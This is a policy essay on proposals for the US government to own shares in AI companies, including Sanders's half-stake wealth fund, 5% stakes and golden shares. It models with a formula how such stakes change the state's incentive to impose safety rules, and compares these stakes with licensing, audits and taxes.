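Sanders wants the government to have half of the votes and half of the seats on each board. That is enough to block a resolution, because a tied vote fails, but not enough to pass one. If managers wanted to release a model that the commission thought was unsafe, the commission's directors could stop the release if it needed the board's approval. If it didn't, they could not impose that requirement on their own, but they could refuse to approve a budget or a share sale until the managers gave way. American Action Forum expects fear of government retribution to make some of the other directors change their positions, which could give the commission a working majority.

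The bill might slow AI more by making it expensive to raise money. According to the American Action Forum, the tax also covers any shares a company issues later, which keeps the government's stake at half. If a company worth $1,000, half of it owned by the fund, raises $100 from new investors, it is then worth $1,100, and the fund's half grows from $500 to $550 without the fund paying anything. The new investors hold shares worth the $100 they paid, which leaves the earlier private owners with $450 instead of $500.

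Every dollar a company raised by selling shares would therefore cost its existing private owners 50 cents. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its flotation and the accompanying private share sale. Under the bill, raising that sum would have moved about $58 billion from its earlier owners to the fund. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead or to build fewer data centres.

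### What a safety rule costs the state

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it restricts the company. Suppose a safety rule costs a firm an amount L in profit before tax, and the tax rate is t. The state loses tL in tax. The owners lose the rest, (1 − t)L, and a state that owns a fraction a of the firm bears that fraction of the owners' loss:

state's loss = tL + a(1 − t)L

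The federal tax rate on company profits is 21%. The table applies the formula to a rule that costs a firm $1 billion. The last column assumes that the rule also prevents $3 billion of expected harm, a tenth of which would have fallen on the public budget.

| State's stake | Lost tax | Loss on shares | Total loss | Net effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $210m | $0 | $210m | $90m gain |
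| 5% | $210m | $40m | $250m | $50m gain |
| 10% | $210m | $79m | $289m | $11m gain |
| 50% | $210m | $395m | $605m | $305m loss |

In every row, the rule is worth adopting because it prevents harm worth three times its cost. A government with no stake or a small one also gains financially from the rule, but a government that owned half of the firm would lose money by adopting it.

The table also suggests that a 5% stake adds only a modest financial incentive. The state already loses tax revenue when the firm's profits fall, and the stake raises its share of the loss from 21% to about 25%. Raising the tax rate to 25% would have the same effect, and few people think that a tax rise of that size would corrupt safety regulators. If a passive 5% stake is dangerous, most of the danger must come from factors the formula omits.

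A larger stake could also improve some decisions. A government with no shares bears only 21% of what a rule costs a firm, so it may adopt rules that cost more than the harm they prevent. If it owned half the firm, it would bear about 60%. But this helps only if the government weighs harm to its citizens as heavily as its own money, and in the example nine tenths of the harm does not affect the budget.

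The government's incentives also depend on whether it owns shares in one lab or in all of them. Suppose officials hold back one company's model, the company loses $1 billion, and its rivals gain $600 million. If the government owns 5% of that company alone, its shares lose about $40 million. If it also owns 5% of each rival, it loses only about $16 million overall. Including every lab, as OpenAI wants, would therefore weaken the government's motive to protect any one of them, but not its motive to protect the whole industry, for instance from a rule that sent customers to Chinese models.

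If OpenAI were the only lab to give the government shares, the government would have an incentive to act against OpenAI's competitors. An order that held back a rival and sent $600 million of profit to OpenAI would raise the value of the government's 5% stake by about $24 million.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the firm pays the full tax rate. AI companies with large losses may pay little or no tax on profits for years, since they can set past losses against later profits, as General Motors did. While a company pays no tax, a rule that costs it $1 billion has no immediate effect on tax revenue. The government would lose $50 million through its shares if it held a 5% stake, and $500 million if it held a 50% stake. It would also lose some tax revenue later, when the company had less profit to tax.

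Share prices also react faster than tax receipts. The fall in a company's value should equal the after-tax profit it will lose, which the formula already counts, but investors may also treat one blocked release as a sign that others will follow. If that took 10% off Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value, a 5% holder would lose $7.5 billion on paper within a day. Anyone could look up the government's loss on its shares, whereas nobody publishes a daily figure for the corporate tax that a safety rule has cost. The fall would embarrass politicians who take credit for a rising share price, as Trump has with Intel.

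Public payments would spread that loss to voters. If a new safety rule cut the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, the yearly payment would eventually fall by about $100 a person. BillTrack50 reports that the bill bases the payout on the fund's average market value, which would soften and delay the fall. Every household would still have a reason to dislike rules that hurt AI companies. Trump Accounts filled with AI shares would have a similar effect without government ownership. Anthropic's fund might also have that effect on the charities and workers who came to depend on it.

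The risk of a serious accident could instead make the government more careful. Japan has paid far more for the Fukushima accident than it could gain from a single TEPCO reactor. But an accident may never happen, or may happen under a later government, while delaying a model costs the companies money immediately.

The effect of these pressures depends on who makes the decisions. In the study of European telephone prices, state ownership mattered much less where regulators were independent. In July 2026 the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its models. If the president's staff control releases, the government has few of the safeguards measured in that study, and even a small stake would be riskier.

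### Powers that need no shares

The government can already stop a model's release without owning a stake in its developer. Huddleston and DeHaven recount that in June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company suspended access to both models for all users. A passive 5% shareholder could not have brought this about with its votes.

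Huddleston and DeHaven use the abrupt export controls as an example of political disruption. An independent regulator that reviewed models before release, under published rules, could have the same power with less room for favouritism. Japan's nuclear regulator used its powers against TEPCO even though the state controlled the company.

The levers differ in what they let the government do and what they cost it.

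| Lever | Can it stop a release? | Inside information? | State's loss if a rule costs the firm $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive 5% stake | No | No more than other shareholders get | $250m |
| Half of the shares, with directors | If the board must approve it | Yes | $605m |
| Golden share | If releases are on its list | Only if the terms require it | $210m |
| Review or licence before release | Yes | Yes | $210m |
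| Compulsory outside audit | No | Yes | $210m |
| Corporate tax raised to 25% | No | No | $250m |

A golden share would avoid the financial conflict of interest, and it could let the government veto the release of a model that had failed a safety test. But at US Steel the president exercises the veto, and it does not expire. If the list of decisions subject to veto were loosely worded, a president with such a share in an AI company could use it to influence the output of the company's models. A licensing law could give the government the same veto over every company, and a company could challenge a refusal in court. The main advantage of a golden share is that the government may be able to get one without waiting for Congress, from a company that needs its approval for something else.

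A law could require AI companies to show their safety tests to outside auditors, who would report to a regulator. This would give the government information about a company without giving it a vote there. Directors also see such documents, but they normally have to keep company business confidential, so a government director might learn about a danger and be unable to warn the public. Audits alone cannot stop a release, so they work best alongside a power to delay releases.

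Taxes would be a simpler way to share the wealth from AI. Axios lists proposals to take a percentage of AI companies' pre-tax income or to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and quotes the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston as saying "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax applies the same rules to every company, including newcomers, and gives the government no reason to protect any company's share price. A token tax would still give the government a financial interest in greater AI use, much as tobacco taxes give it an interest in cigarette sales.

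Shares have one advantage over taxes on profits, which is that a government with 5% of an AI company's shares would have its part of any gain in value immediately. The company can become worth a trillion dollars before it pays much tax, and its owners usually pay no tax on the gain until they sell.

### The case for public ownership

Sanders argues that the public should share in the profits from AI because it supplied the raw material. Companies trained their models on books, journalism, computer code and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without asking or paying them. He compares this work to a public resource like oil. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund that paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's summary, and Norway's oil fund is worth more than $2 trillion.

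Supporters can also argue that government stakes should carry voting rights. A regulator usually learns about a model when the company is ready to release it, after the company has spent the money and announced a date. A director can hear about it while managers are still choosing what to build. Directors with a legal duty to put public safety above profit, and protection from shareholder lawsuits for doing so, could argue for delay while it would still cost the company little. They would also represent people who hold no shares, which no current director has to do. This argument is stronger than the one about money, because taxes can raise money but do not give the public a representative on the board.

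The president would nominate the commissioners who represent the public from names supplied by Congress, but the commission would be independent only if he could not dismiss its members at will. The Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the official who runs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If it allowed the same here, a president could control half of the votes in every large AI company by replacing any commissioner who disagreed with him.

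Sanders's office adds that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and the payments households had come to expect would fall too. The bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, though a later Congress could do so with other money. Bortolotti and Faccio found that governments have been more willing to aid firms they still control.

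### The critics and some replies

In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, also written for the Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) warn that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of the government's shares. An agency choosing an AI supplier might favour a company that the government partly owns. A president might also press companies to serve his political goals and justify this as protecting the public's investment.

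The other cases support parts of this. British and Japanese regulators punished firms that their own governments partly owned. The US government reportedly threatened to use its veto at US Steel to keep a plant running. The danger is greatest where a president can direct the officials who make the decision.

Before the government held any shares in Anthropic, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands, and the administration later imposed the export controls. This weakens the critics' claim that government ownership is what would bring politics into AI. It also weakens the supporters' claim that the government needs shares to have leverage over AI companies. The government already has leverage, but it lacks a set of rules for using it.

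Huddleston and DeHaven also question whether any such deal would be voluntary, because the government already affects AI companies through contracts, competition cases and permits for data centres. Intel's board papers record an official warning that rejection would have consequences, and Primack thinks Nvidia should take Trump's comments literally for that reason. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who argues that Sanders's plan would violate the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking private property without just compensation. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, and a court would have to decide whether a demand for half of a company qualifies as one.

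American Action Forum mainly worries that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may stop competing hard if the same owner has directors on all their boards. American law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors for this reason. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, because the commission's directors would all have the same goals.

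People who think AI labs are racing too fast to be careful might see less competition as a benefit. A government that owned half of every domestic lab would gain little when one overtook another, and could ask them all to wait for a safety test. It could also let them all raise prices at customers' expense. Foreign labs would not be included, so the more AI work customers could send abroad, the less a joint delay would achieve.

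Huddleston and DeHaven compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996, when nobody could have picked the companies that would succeed, and say that government ownership would lock in today's leaders. This objection applies well to a plan in which the current leaders each donate 5%. It applies less to Sanders's bill, which would cover any company that reached the size limit, although the owners of a new company would know that success would mean losing half of their shares. They also warn that the government might influence what chatbots say or gain access to users' data. That risk is more serious if the government owns half of a company and has directors on its board than if it is a passive shareholder.

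### Whether the stakes would end

Rescue stakes like the one in General Motors were meant to be temporary. Huddleston and DeHaven object that the AI proposals would instead make the government an owner as a matter of policy. None of the proposals includes a date for selling the shares. This is consistent with the purpose of a public wealth fund, which holds shares so it can keep paying citizens.

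A government that paid nothing for its shares could never sell them at a loss, so it would not face the embarrassment that helped delay the sale of RBS. But the case of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggests that governments find it hard to give up a stake that pays them every year. Sanders's fund would pay out about $350 billion a year, well over twice what the two firms paid in 2013, and voters would receive much of it directly.

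The payments might still shrink the stake, because the fund would need cash and might have to sell shares if the companies reinvested everything and paid no dividends. If it sold 5% of its holding each year and did not replace the shares, its 50% stake would fall to about 30% after ten years, and the commission would lose its power to block decisions. The fund would also have to sell roughly four times as much every year as Anthropic raised in its record flotation, which was about $93.5 billion according to EconoTimes.

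To keep its half of the shares, the fund would need the companies to pay it the $350 billion as dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year that they could not spend on chips, data centres or safety research.
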